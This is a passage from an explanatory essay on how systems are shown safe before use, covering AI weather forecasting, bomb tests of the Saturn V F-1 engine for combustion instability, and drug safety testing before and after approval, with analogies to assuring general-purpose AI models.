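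The physical model also made the comparison meaningful, because ECMWF didn't have to decide how accurate a forecast must be to be safe, only whether AIFS was more accurate than the system its users already relied on. ECMWF still runs the physical model, on a 9-kilometre grid compared with about 30 kilometres for AIFS, and calls it indispensable. America's weather agency, NOAA, has also put AI models into operation to supplement its physical ones. In *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* (Jacobs), an agency official attributes much of the AI models' skill to training data that came mostly from the older models.

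The networks still depend on the theory. They learned from data that physical models helped to produce, and most start from an analysis that a physical model helps to compute. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a trial of forecasts made directly from observations, which would remove the need for that analysis.

The record is also much stronger for common weather than for extremes. A network's forecasts of ordinary rain can be checked every day, but its forecasts of record-breaking storms can be checked only when one happens, so forecasters still need the physical model for those storms. To accept a general-purpose AI model in the same way, a developer would need a way to find out within days whether each answer was right or did harm. For many uses nobody has one, and there is no older system built on known equations to check the answers against.

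## Combustion instability: can provoked failure replace prediction?

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and each engine burned about two and a half tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The engineers who built the F-1 couldn't predict when this burning would become violently unstable, but they could test how the engine recovered from a disturbance. They set off small bombs inside running engines and timed how quickly the burning settled down. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have to wait for a record-breaking storm to find out how well they predict one.

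Pressure waves travel back and forth in any closed chamber. In the F-1, the most troublesome one ran around the chamber's axis about 500 times a second. Such a wave normally fades because friction and the gas leaving through the nozzle carry its energy away, but burning can replace that energy. In 1878 the British physicist Lord Rayleigh stated that heat strengthens the wave if it is released while the pressure is above average and weakens it if released while the pressure is below average.

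Write p′ for the pressure's deviation from its average and q′ for the deviation in the rate of heat release. The energy that burning adds to the wave is proportional to p′q′, averaged over a cycle. If both vary smoothly at a frequency f, and the heat lags the pressure by a time τ, then

average of p′q′ = ½ × P × Q × cos(2πfτ),

where P and Q are the sizes of the two swings. The wave grows if this gain exceeds the losses, a condition that engineers call Rayleigh's criterion.

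At 500 cycles a second, one cycle lasts 2 milliseconds. With no lag, the cosine is 1 and the burning strengthens the wave as much as it can. With a lag of 1 millisecond, the cosine is −1 and the burning damps the wave. The cosine is 0.31 at a lag of 0.4 milliseconds and −0.31 at 0.6, so a change of 0.2 milliseconds in the lag can switch the burning from strengthening the wave to weakening it.

### Why nobody could calculate the lag

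Propellant entered the F-1 through the injector, a metal plate a metre across and full of small holes. Jets from neighbouring holes collided, spread into fans and broke into drops, which evaporated, mixed and burned. A pressure wave disturbs all of these steps. Calculations for the project suggested that the oxygen evaporated within about 7.6 centimetres of the plate. A drop that kept its injection speed of about 46 metres per second would cover that distance in 1.6 milliseconds. If designers misjudged this time by a third, they would be wrong by a quarter of the wave's cycle, which is the difference between burning that drives the wave most strongly and burning that does not drive it at all.

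In *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, Oefelein and Yang (1993) list sprays, turbulence and chemistry among the reasons combustion instability was hard to predict. Two decades after the last F-1 flew, they still considered full-scale engine tests the largest and most reliable source of information for designers.

Between January 1959 and May 1960 engineers ran 44 tests of full-size injectors at about two-thirds of the final thrust, and 20 of them went unstable, with pressure swings larger than the chamber's average pressure. The engine had ten times the thrust of the largest then in production, and Biggs (2023), in *F-1 Saturn V First Stage Engine*, recalls that some people expected an engine this big to be unstable whatever the engineers did. But a series of demonstration firings in a solid steel chamber, each lasting about half a second,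 all went smoothly, and the engineers concluded that the design was probably stable.

The engine went unstable seven times in the first year of tests, in roughly 10% of runs. Biggs points out that the short firings could have detected only an engine that was always unstable. If 10% of runs fail at random, ten runs in a row will all pass 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%.

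Until the engineers reached full thrust, these failures were mostly a nuisance, because a sensor shut the engine down before it was damaged. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021) reports that on 28 June 1962 an instability tore both fuel lines off an engine, which kept running on oxygen and burned up. Ten more damaging episodes followed, two of which destroyed the engine.

NASA and the engine's maker, Rocketdyne, responded in October 1962 with Project First, a programme that accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development. Engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, metal walls that stand up from the plate and divide it into compartments. These could have made 210 combinations, but Oefelein and Yang's table lists only 32, and one of those got two-thirds of the tests. More than half of the combinations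 got four tests or fewer, which is often enough to reject a design but never enough to accept one.

Project First began with three injectors, all of which went unstable on their own and stayed unstable until the engineers cut off the propellant. One design came in versions with and without baffles. The version with baffles went unstable more often, but its pressure swings were about 65% of the average pressure instead of 150%. The engineers mostly pursued that version because the smaller swings were less likely to wreck the engine.

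### An engine that ran quietly and was not stable

A simplified equation shows how an engine can run quietly and still be dangerous. Let A be the height of the pressure wave as a fraction of the average pressure, and suppose that losses shrink small waves while burning feeds large ones more than in proportion:

growth of A per second = −50A + 100A².

A wave of 0.1 shrinks because −5 + 1 is negative, while a wave of 1 grows because −50 + 100 is positive. The threshold is 0.5. If the engine's own disturbances never exceed 0.1, it will run quietly however long the test lasts, but a single large shock could still destroy it.

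The bomb test supplied the large shock. Engineers mounted a little under a gram of powder in the side of the chamber, in a case that burned away. The charge usually exploded within a second after the engine reached full thrust. The chamber pressure roughly doubled, from an average of 77 atmospheres to more than 150. Instruments then recorded how long the engine took to return to steady burning.

The limit was eventually 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles of the wave. If "recovered" means the wave has shrunk to a twentieth of its original height, each cycle must be at least 12% weaker than the one before. Engineers call this ability to recover from a large disturbance "dynamic stability".

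In June 1963 the project chose an injector for the preliminary flight rating tests, the first formal hurdle before flight. Engines and test chambers with this injector ran for a total of 11,040 seconds without going unstable on their own. An F-1 had to burn for 165 seconds on a mission, so this equaled the burn time of about 67 engines in flight, and only 65 F-1s ever flew. Judged only by running without failure, the injector's record in 1963 was therefore about as good as the F-1's when the Saturn V retired.

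Yet it did not reliably recover from a bomb. Its recovery time averaged 108 milliseconds in five rated tests, and a test injector of the same design took between 10 and 530 milliseconds. Biggs recalls that by the third year of testing, engines no longer went unstable spontaneously, but nine bombed tests still went unstable.

Oefelein and Yang's account explains the discrepancy. Engineers suspected that pulses in the propellant passages were setting off the instability, so they fitted dams, inserts and flow diverters to calm the flow. These parts removed the usual triggers, and the engine stopped going unstable on its own, but none of them helped it recover once a large wave had started. Any new trigger, such as a faulty valve or a badly drilled hole, could have brought the problem back.

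### From 108 milliseconds to 46

The injector for the next formal hurdle, the flight rating tests, recovered in 46 milliseconds on average over seven tests. The averages come from very few tests, so the difference between them is rough. Several individual changes had much larger effects:

| Change | Average recovery before | Average recovery after | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger fuel holes, so slower jets | No reliable recovery | 183 ms | Yes |
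| Fuel jets that meet further from the plate, and slower fuel | 183 ms | 27 ms | Yes |
| Oxygen jets beside the baffles turned away from them | About 60 ms | Under 13 ms | Yes |
| Wider gap between the outermost jets and the wall | 165 ms | 7 ms | No |

These figures come from different test injectors, so the improvements in each row can't be added together. The wider gap worked best, but it made the engine less efficient, as did an outward-sloping ring around the edge of the plate. The engine with the ring recovered from a bomb in under 20 milliseconds, but it got about 5% less thrust from each kilogram of propellant than the comparable injector with baffles. Engineers could have had a stable engine fairly early if they had accepted lower efficiency.

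The engineers chose larger fuel holes by physical reasoning. Experiments at Princeton had linked the spinning wave to burning close to the plate, where the pressure swings were greatest. The same amount of fuel flows more slowly through a larger hole and forms bigger drops, which take longer to evaporate and so burn further downstream. In Rayleigh's terms, the engineers moved q′ to a place where p′ was smaller. They changed the angle of the fuel jets for the same reason. When they changed only the angle, leaving the fuel speed almost the same, an injector that had never recovered began to recover, taking 149 milliseconds on average.

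The reasoning was less reliable near the baffles. Turning the oxygen jets away from them did more than any other change to stabilize the flight rating injector, apparently because it reduced burning in a confined space. Removing those jets altogether, which by the same reasoning should have helped even more, raised one injector's recovery time from 16 to 132 milliseconds. Another injector without the jets recovered in 29 milliseconds.

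No injector without baffles ever recovered from a bomb. Engineers knew that baffles obstruct the sideways motion of the gas, but the number of compartments made no consistent difference to recovery, and most of the burning occurred beyond the baffles' tips. One conjecture was that the baffles sheltered small flames that kept the rest of the mixture alight.

Engineers also tried to calculate what would make an engine stable. After a bomb went off, an engine often quietened and then surged again at irregular intervals. Rocketdyne's *Project First, F-1 Combustion Stability Program Report*, which covers the last three months of 1964, describes a mathematical model of this surging that included the oxygen pipes. According to the model, the injector would be stable if the pressure drop on the oxygen side rose to 2.6 megapascals. Engineers modified an injector to reach 2.4 megapascals, and the surging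 persisted. Because the pressure drop was still slightly below the recommended figure, the test didn't quite refute the model, but it gave nobody a reason to rely on it.

Another explanation fit the evidence better. Some of the fuel ran down the chamber wall as a film to cool it, and engineers thought the bomb's pressure waves tore pockets of fuel from the film and threw them into the flames. This would account for the surges' irregular timing and why they sometimes stopped by themselves. When the engineers cut the film from 10.9% of the fuel to 4.6%, surging became much less common and the engine more efficient.

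Engineers never fully explained the "buzz", a faint, steady oscillation at 500 cycles a second that appeared as recovery times improved. It was rarely destructive, but in an engine with poor damping it could trigger larger waves. Longer baffles barely affected it, so it was not simply a weak version of the familiar spinning wave. One hypothesis was that it arose because hot gas could not circulate steadily between the oxygen jets. Engineers drilled 146 extra pairs of holes to remove the need for that circulation, and the buzz weakened but didn't go away.

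Engineers used physical ideas to decide what to try, and the bomb test to find out which ideas were right. The test was much more informative than counting failures. Engineers would need more than 400 ordinary runs of each design to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. By measuring recovery times, they could detect a large improvement in a handful of tests.

By November 1965 another version of the injector had completed its stability demonstrations, consistently recovering within 45 milliseconds, compared with the 100 milliseconds required a year earlier. Engineers also tested this version from about 79% to 119% of rated thrust and with different ratios of oxygen to fuel. It recovered fastest near its normal operating conditions.

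### How much 65 flights could show

From 1967 to 1973, 65 F-1s flew on 13 rockets without any combustion instability, according to NASA. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, this shows only that the rate of instability was below about 4.5% per engine. At 4.5%, about one launch in five would have had an unstable engine. Biggs also describes 336 ground tests without a failure. The engineers had declared in advance that each test would count, so they could not discard a bad run afterwards. These tests give a bound of 0.9% per engine, or about one launch in 23, which would still be high for a rocket that carries people.

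Bomb tests improve on these figures because an engine goes unstable in flight only if two things happen:

chance of instability = chance of a large disturbance × chance of not recovering from it.

Suppose engineers see no large natural disturbance in 60 ordinary runs, and the engine recovers from all 60 bombs. The chance of a large disturbance in a run and the chance that the engine fails to recover from one are then each below 5%, and their product is below 0.25%, with about 90% confidence overall. Without the bombs, engineers would need roughly a thousand ordinary runs to establish the same bound. The calculation works only if they watch the pressure for disturbances that die away, as well as for failures.

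The bomb test also assumes that an engine recovers from a natural disturbance at least as easily as from the bomb. Engineers had some reason to believe this, because their instruments had shown which waves destroyed engines, the bomb excited those same waves, and they could measure the size of its pressure jump. An engine that can damp a large wave will usually damp a smaller one of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini deny that software has a comparable scale for disturbances, and nobody has found one for the hostile prompts used to stress-test AI models.

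A bomb set off at full thrust reveals little about how an engine starts, and it doesn't test for faults in the surrounding pipes and tanks. F-1 engineers tested for some of these problems by firing every engine alone for the length of a mission, then again with four others in the finished rocket stage. On the eleventh stage, a mechanic had installed a hydraulic line over a cover that someone had left in place, and the resulting fuel leak caught fire. Biggs thinks finding the fault on the ground probably prevented a disaster in flight.

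### Engines that failed in flight

The upper stage of an Ariane 5 left two satellites in too low an orbit on 12 July 2001. Arianespace, the launch company, said its inquiry board had found combustion instability during the ignition of the stage's Aestus engine. The engine produced too little thrust, used up one propellant early and shut down too soon. According to SpaceDaily, the board attributed the pressure swings to an interaction between the stage's propellant pipes and the passages inside the engine.

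The Ariane 5 was already in commercial service when this interaction appeared. An engine on a test stand may draw its propellant through different pipes from those in the rocket, so such an interaction may occur only in flight. Bombing the engine at full thrust might not have revealed it either, because it occurred at ignition.

An earlier European failure provides less clear evidence. The second Ariane 1, L02, failed on 23 May 1980, and the failure is usually attributed to combustion instability in one of its Viking engines. DLR's *On 24 December 1979, the first European launcher lifted off* reports that engineers tested and qualified the Viking at Lampoldshausen in Germany. But L02 was one of four test flights ESA made before declaring the launcher itself qualified, so part of its purpose was to expose such problems.

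The Saturn V also provides an example, though not of combustion instability. Paul Coffman, who managed development of the J-2 engine used in the upper stages, describes it in a talk published alongside Biggs's. In 1968 the third-stage engine of an uncrewed Saturn V failed to restart in orbit. It had passed five engine tests and two tests in its stage without anything unusual. Investigators suspected a thin, flexible section of the fuel line to the igniter. On the ground, the cold hydrogen inside had condensed air on the outside of that section, which damped its vibration. In space there was no air to condense, so the section vibrated until it broke. More ground tests of the same kind would have been falsely reassuring too, because the condensed air would have protected the line each time.

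### Measuring the distance to instability

NASA tried to avoid the F-1's long search for a stable injector by using experience from earlier engines to design one for the M-1, a later hydrogen engine of similar thrust. In *M-1 Injector Development*, Dankhoff, Johnsen and colleagues (1968) report that some programmes had gone through as many as 100 full-size injectors by "cut and try".

They knew from an empirical correlation that hydrogen engines were more stable when the hydrogen entered much faster than the oxygen. Researchers could find the limit by gradually cooling the hydrogen, which makes it denser and slower, until the engine became unstable. In one research injector this happened at a speed ratio of about 6.5, regardless of the temperature or the size of the openings. The J-2 normally ran at a ratio of 12.5. The M-1's designers chose about 18 and added baffles in case the correlation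 did not hold.

The M-1 injector showed no instability at its rated conditions and developed sound-driven instability only when engineers made the hydrogen much colder than it would be in use. Like the bomb, the cooling provoked a failure, but it also showed how far normal operation was from instability. That margin was specific to the injector. The J-2 went unstable by itself at a ratio of 2.6, not 6.5, so designers couldn't apply one engine's limit to another without testing. The M-1 never flew, and its design drew on two earlier hydrogen engines that already worked. The F-1's designers had started from smaller kerosene engines and found that those lessons did not hold at the larger size.

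Calculation has since improved. In 2016 researchers simulated a small hydrogen engine with 42 injectors, computing the larger eddies directly, and compared the results with tests at two operating conditions. The simulation reproduced the engine's quiet running at one condition and the spinning wave at the other. It also showed an instability that only a large enough initial disturbance could trigger, as in the simplified equation above. But the tests had already shown which condition was unstable, and the engine was far smaller than an F-1.

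Simulations like this can help designers choose which injectors to build and understand why one failed, but they are not yet an accepted substitute for stability tests on a new full-size engine. In those tests, engineers disturb the engine with small explosive charges or pulses of gas and measure how long it takes to recover.

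## Drugs before approval: how far a trial speaks for later patients

The F-1's engineers could wreck injectors until they found one that recovered. Drug developers are not allowed to search for the harmful dose in people that way, so they search for it in animals and start human volunteers well below it. They then give the drug to more people for longer, each time assuming that the next group will respond much as the last one did. A regulator that approves a drug for long-term use makes the same assumption about perhaps millions of patients, usually on evidence from one or two thousand people.

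### From a rat to a first human dose

Toxicologists give groups of animals increasing doses of a new drug and look for the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harm compared with untreated animals. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) explains how to calculate a first dose for healthy volunteers from that dose.

Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones, so FDA compares doses per square metre of body surface, which for rats means dividing by 6.2. That gives about 8 milligrams per kilogram for a person. FDA then divides by a safety factor, normally 10:

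50 ÷ 6.2 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.8 milligrams per kilogram,

or about 48 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. Developers test more than one species and, unless they know which one resembles humans best, use the one that gives the lowest answer. If dogs tolerated only 5 milligrams per kilogram, the dog's divisor of 1.8 would bring the first dose down to 0.28.

The 6.2 comes from an empirical correlation. Researchers in the 1960s found that people and several animals tolerated similar doses of cancer drugs per square metre of body surface, which grows roughly with weight to the power of 0.67. In later analyses of the same drugs, an exponent of 0.75 fitted better, and pharmacologists often assume that exponent for how fast a body clears a drug. Using 0.75 would raise the first human dose calculated from a 250-gram rat from 0.8 to about 1.3. FDA kept 0.67, partly because it gives lower doses, and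 concedes that no data show which conversion is best for this purpose.

The factor of 10 has even less justification. FDA calls it "a historically accepted value". *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* lists some of the evidence, including a study of 40 cancer drugs in which a tenth of the highest dose that dogs and monkeys tolerated still carried a 3% risk of being toxic to people. For poisonous metal compounds, the toxic dose in rats was between 2.5 and 152 times the toxic dose in people, with an average ratio of 12. Dividing by 62, as in the example above, would cover the average ratio but not the highest.

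FDA therefore advises a larger safety factor when animals suffer severe or irreversible harm, when harm comes without warning signs or rises steeply with the dose, and when no drug acting on the same target has been tested in people. Animal studies can also miss symptoms such as headaches, which animals can't report.

### Three phases

In phase 1, doctors give a small group of people a low dose, watch them, and then give the next group more. They usually recruit a few dozen healthy volunteers. For cancer drugs they recruit patients instead, and often treat three at a time. If none of the three has a serious reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more people get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if all three are well. At a dose that would seriously harm one patient in three, this rule still lets the doctors go higher with a probability of

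(2/3)³ + 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² × (2/3)³ ≈ 0.43.

Groups this small reliably reveal only very common harms. The method also assumes that harm appears before the next group gets its dose.

Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to help, and at what dose, in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to either the drug or an alternative, such as a placebo or the usual treatment. Suppose one person in ten carries an undiscovered gene that makes the drug dangerous. In a trial with 500 patients in each group, chance will put about 50 carriers in each, give or take about seven. Randomisation balances the groups even for causes that no one has identified, so doctors can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the drug.

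An independent committee usually checks the results while a phase 3 trial is running and can stop the trial early. It needs stopping rules fixed in advance, because each extra look is another chance to mistake random variation for a drug effect. If the committee looked five times and stopped whenever the difference passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a drug with no effect would appear to work or do harm in about 14% of trials. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence at the early looks. When a trial stops early because the drug works, fewer patients will have taken it for long enough to reveal late harms.

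The figure of about 1,500 people for long-term drugs comes from ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). ICH is a body through which European, Japanese and American regulators agree on common standards. Of the 1,500, it expects 300 to 600 to take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. Roughly a fifth of the long-term medicines in one European sample fell short of these numbers. The chance of seeing at least one case of a harm depends on how common it is and which group it would show up in:

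| Share of patients harmed | Among 1,500 people | Among 600 treated for six months | Among 100 treated for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 6% | 1% |

The first column covers only harms that appear quickly, because most of the 1,500 take the drug for a short time. ICH justifies the small long-term groups by observing that most side effects first appear within a few months. It does not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000.

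Doctors may also see a harm without recognising that the drug caused it. A slight increase in a common illness is much harder to notice than a strange new illness. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. A year-long trial with 750 patients on the drug and 750 on a placebo would have about 11 heart attacks in the drug group and seven or eight in the placebo group, a difference that often arises by chance. Each group would need about 7,700 patients for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. ICH therefore wants larger trials when a drug might add to an existing risk of illness or death, and also when the benefit is small or most patients who take the drug will not benefit.

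### From trial patients to later ones

Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial similar, but it doesn't make them representative of the patients who will take the drug later. Suppose a drug harms 1% of patients without a certain gene variant and 11% of those with it. In a trial where 10% of patients carry the variant, the drug will harm 2% of patients overall. In a country where 40% of people carry it, the drug will harm 5% of patients, even if the trial was run without mistakes.

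Regulators can still extend the results to later patients because much usually stays the same. Later patients have the same organs and largely the same enzymes as the people in the trial. Most effects of a drug grow gradually with the dose, so someone who absorbs 10% more than average gets a somewhat stronger effect rather than a completely different one. The factory keeps making the same molecule to the same purity. Doctors can also check whether a patient resembles those in the trial, at least in age, kidney function and other traits known to matter. This last reason is the weakest, because trials often leave out very old people, pregnant women and people who take many other drugs.

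Stanovsky and colleagues are right that theory guides the choice of patients for a trial. For example, when developers know that the kidneys remove a drug, they study patients with weak kidneys separately. But much of this knowledge comes from regularities that doctors observed in earlier drugs. Random assignment protects a comparison against causes that the theory leaves out. The worst failures in early trials happened when one of these regularities did not hold and nobody knew it.

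### A five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys tolerated

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London took the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. Two others received a placebo. The antibody binds to CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells, and stimulates these white blood cells, which help direct the immune response. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that all six men had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes, as their immune systems released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

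Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, the toxicologist Jennifer Sims later showed that the standard method reduces this to 16 milligrams per kilogram after the adjustment for body surface, and to 1.6 after the safety factor of 10. TeGenero used a factor of 160 and gave the men 0.1, which was cautious by the usual rules. FDA's guidance makes an exception for large proteins injected into the blood, which it scales by weight alone. On that basis the starting dose could have been 5 milligrams per kilogram, unless somebody had raised the safety factor because the target was new.

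Sims then calculated the dose from what the antibody does. If C is the concentration of a drug and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of its targets, then

share of targets occupied ≈ C/(C + K).

At 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram man receives 7 milligrams. In 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. K is 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so the drug occupies 18.7/20.6, or about 90%, of its target. That much may be safe for a drug that blocks its target, but TGN1412 switched its target on. Sims thinks less than 10% would have been more appropriate, which means a dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the men received.

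This is good evidence that partial knowledge of a mechanism can protect people when a fitted rule doesn't. But Sims made the calculation after everybody knew that the dose had been too high, and choosing 10% took judgement. A low starting dose also only postpones the problem, because doctors have to raise it until the drug has an effect. Sims warns that some drugs act like a switch, so the step before the dangerous one looks harmless.

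Researchers took longer to find out why the tests in monkeys had given no warning. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that in 25 monkeys the part of CD28 outside the cell was identical to the human one, and the antibody bound to it similarly, yet the monkeys' T cells did not respond. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* dates the first probable explanation to 2010, after researchers had disproved others. In humans the antibody strongly activates a type of T cell that remembers earlier infections. Monkeys have such cells too, but theirs do not carry CD28, a difference that *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* says was unknown in 2006. TeGenero's reason for thinking monkeys and people were alike was true but incomplete.

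A slower trial would have limited the harm without any of this knowledge. The doctors started the infusions ten minutes apart, so all eight men had received theirs within an hour and a half of the first. All the men who got the drug had a headache or back pain within about 95 minutes. If the doctors had given the drug to one man and waited two hours, they could have spared the other five.

### Harm that appeared after nine weeks

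The most serious harm from fialuridine, a drug against hepatitis B, appeared only after more than two months of treatment. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients who were meant to take it for six months. For the first eight weeks their side effects were fairly mild, and the amount of virus in their blood fell steeply. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) recounts that in June one patient's liver failed. The doctors told everyone to stop taking the drug, but six more patients developed severe toxicity over the next few weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two had liver transplants.

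The animal tests had covered four species. Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014), in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, list daily doses at which the animals showed no significant abnormalities. The last column applies FDA's later method to them:

| Animal | Daily dose tolerated (mg/kg) | Duration | First human dose by the 2005 method (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 90 days | 0.17 |
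| Mouse | 50 | 90 days | 0.41 |
| Monkey | 25 | 30 days | 0.81 |
| Rat | 500 | 30 days | 8.1 |

The patients took 0.1 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day. The method would have allowed the lower dose. It would also have allowed the higher dose based on the figures for every animal except the dog.

No single day's dose was dangerous by itself. Five patients who took no more than 200 milligrams in total had no toxicity, while those whose livers failed had taken between 551 and 1,753 milligrams. On the lower dose, a 70-kilogram patient would need 79 days to reach 551 milligrams. The drug probably damaged the liver cells' mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and the damage kept getting worse after patients stopped taking it. A doctor who starts with a low dose and raises it slowly relies on harm appearing early enough for stopping the drug to help.

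There were hints of fialuridine's toxicity in earlier trials. In one, 24 patients took the drug for 28 days with mild side effects, and one of them died four months later. The Institute of Medicine committee considers him the drug's first clear victim, although he had gallbladder surgery between the trial and his death. In another trial, three of the four patients who took a second course died within six months. All three were already seriously ill, and even in retrospect the committee thought other causes more plausible. Neither trial compared these patients with equally ill people who took something else, so nobody could say how many deaths to expect without the drug.

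The usual sign of liver damage, a rise in certain blood enzymes, was unreliable as well. In hepatitis B, these enzymes also rise when a treatment is working and the immune system attacks infected cells, so the investigators had reason to find a rise encouraging. When the livers did fail, the enzymes changed very little. According to the committee, the investigators stopped the trial quickly in June because they had misgivings about the earlier death.

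Supporters of testing can fairly say that staged exposure worked in both cases, since the drugs harmed six people in one trial and seven in the other, and neither drug reached pharmacies. The harm was still serious, and keeping the trials small protected later patients better than it protected the volunteers.

### How well animals predict harm in people

In a survey of twelve drug companies published in 2000, Olson and colleagues collected 221 harms that 150 compounds had caused in people. *Animal to human translation* reports that animals had shown a corresponding harm in 71% of cases. The figure was 43% for rodents alone and 63% for other animals alone. Tamaki and colleagues later studied 142 drugs approved in Japan and found corresponding effects in animals for only 48% of 1,256 side effects.

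The two studies differ even more for particular organs. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* reports agreement on heart and circulation problems above 80% in Olson's data and below 30% in Tamaki's. This may be partly because Tamaki counted side effects of approved drugs, which had already passed every earlier test, whereas Olson's compounds included some that developers were still investigating.

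These percentages leave out false alarms. A group of companies known as the IQ consortium compared animal and human findings for 182 drugs. In its data, a clean animal result was followed by a clean human result 86% of the time, which the concordance study takes to mean that safety in animals strongly predicts safety in people. But this depends on how common harm was to begin with. *Six decades of evidence* gives two more of the consortium's figures: animals showed 48% of the harms that people had, and were clean in 84% of the cases in which people were. Together the figures imply that people were harmed in about 20% of cases. For 1,000 cases, that works out as follows:

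| | Harm in people | No harm in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Without any animal test, a prediction of "no harm" in people would have been right 80% of the time. After a clean animal test, it would have been right in 672 of 776 cases, or about 87% (the consortium's own figure is slightly lower because of rounding). An animal test that finds harm is more informative, since it raises the chance of harm in people from 20% to 43%.

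That is a modest gain, and some critics think even less of the tests. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* maintains that no substantial, robust evidence shows they reliably predict human responses. However, animal tests are hard to judge from any of these studies, because developers drop many compounds that poison animals and nobody ever tries those compounds in people. Some would have been deadly and others might have been good medicines, but nobody knows how many of each. The studies also count whether a harm appeared at all, whereas animal tests are mainly used to find a dose at which it probably won't appear.

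In April 2025 FDA announced a plan to phase out its requirement for animal tests of antibodies and some other drugs, in favour of computer models and tests on human cells and laboratory-grown tissue. In December it proposed cutting back long monkey studies for many antibodies. Later work on TGN1412 and fialuridine supports the idea. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes how, after the London trial, researchers fixed the antibody to a surface before exposing human white blood cells to it, and the cells released large amounts of cytokines. For fialuridine, Xu and colleagues used mice in which human cells had replaced most of the liver. On 400 milligrams per kilogram a day, one of the 15 mice died and the rest were so lethargic that the researchers stopped after four days, while ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for two weeks. At 2.5 milligrams,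 ten times the higher dose in the human trial, blood tests still showed liver damage within two weeks. Another antiviral drug of the same general type that does not harm people's livers did not harm the mice's either.

But the researchers designed these tests when they already knew what to look for. Ordinary human-cell tests, without the surface, had not given a clear warning about TGN1412. To find out whether the new methods are better, researchers have to try them on drugs whose effects in people are still unknown and count the misses and false alarms, as others have done for animal tests.

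### When a trial adds little

Manufacturers can sometimes skip most of the testing in patients. To sell a generic version of an ordinary pill, a company has to show that it contains the same active molecule and produces similar levels in the blood, typically in a few dozen volunteers, but does not have to show again that the drug works.

Antibodies and other biologic medicines are harder to copy, because living cells make them and no two batches are exactly alike. Regulators call a close copy a biosimilar, and for years they generally expected its manufacturer to compare it with the original in a trial in patients. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the lawyer Wendy Netter Epstein and the pharmaceutical scientist Sarfaraz Niazi argue that such a trial often adds little to a detailed comparison of the two products' chemistry, structure,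 function and pharmacology. Niazi develops biologic drugs and so has an interest in the question, but FDA has been moving toward the same view.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose half of all patients respond to the original, and a trial gives 300 patients the original and 300 the copy. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/300) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points. A copy that worked for 45% of patients instead of 50% would often pass unnoticed. Laboratory instruments can detect much smaller differences between the two molecules, and long experience with the original helps analysts judge which of those differences matter.

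Epstein and Niazi contrast this with an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has yet tested in people. They would insist on a trial however convincing the drug's mechanism looks in a model, and the high failure rate of drugs in late trials suggests they are right. They want regulators to ask which uncertainty each study is meant to remove, and to drop the study if something else has already removed it.

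People who think assurance needs theory can point out that regulators here accept knowledge in place of a trial. But an analyst comparing two antibodies needs to know only which features of the molecule affect what it does, not why the original works, and the comparison is useful because the original was once tested on patients. Regulators have often approved a copy because it matched the original, but they have seldom approved a new kind of drug on the basis of its mechanism alone.

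An exact copy of an AI model needs no new test for the same use. But if the model is trained further, nobody can yet show from its weights that it will behave as it did before, so it is closer to a new drug than to a biosimilar.

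## Drugs after approval: the harm that trials miss

The FDA approves a new drug when its reviewers judge that the benefits outweigh the harms found so far. They often have to revise that judgement once far more people are taking the drug. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had needed at least one safety action. For half of these, the first action came within 4.2 years of approval.

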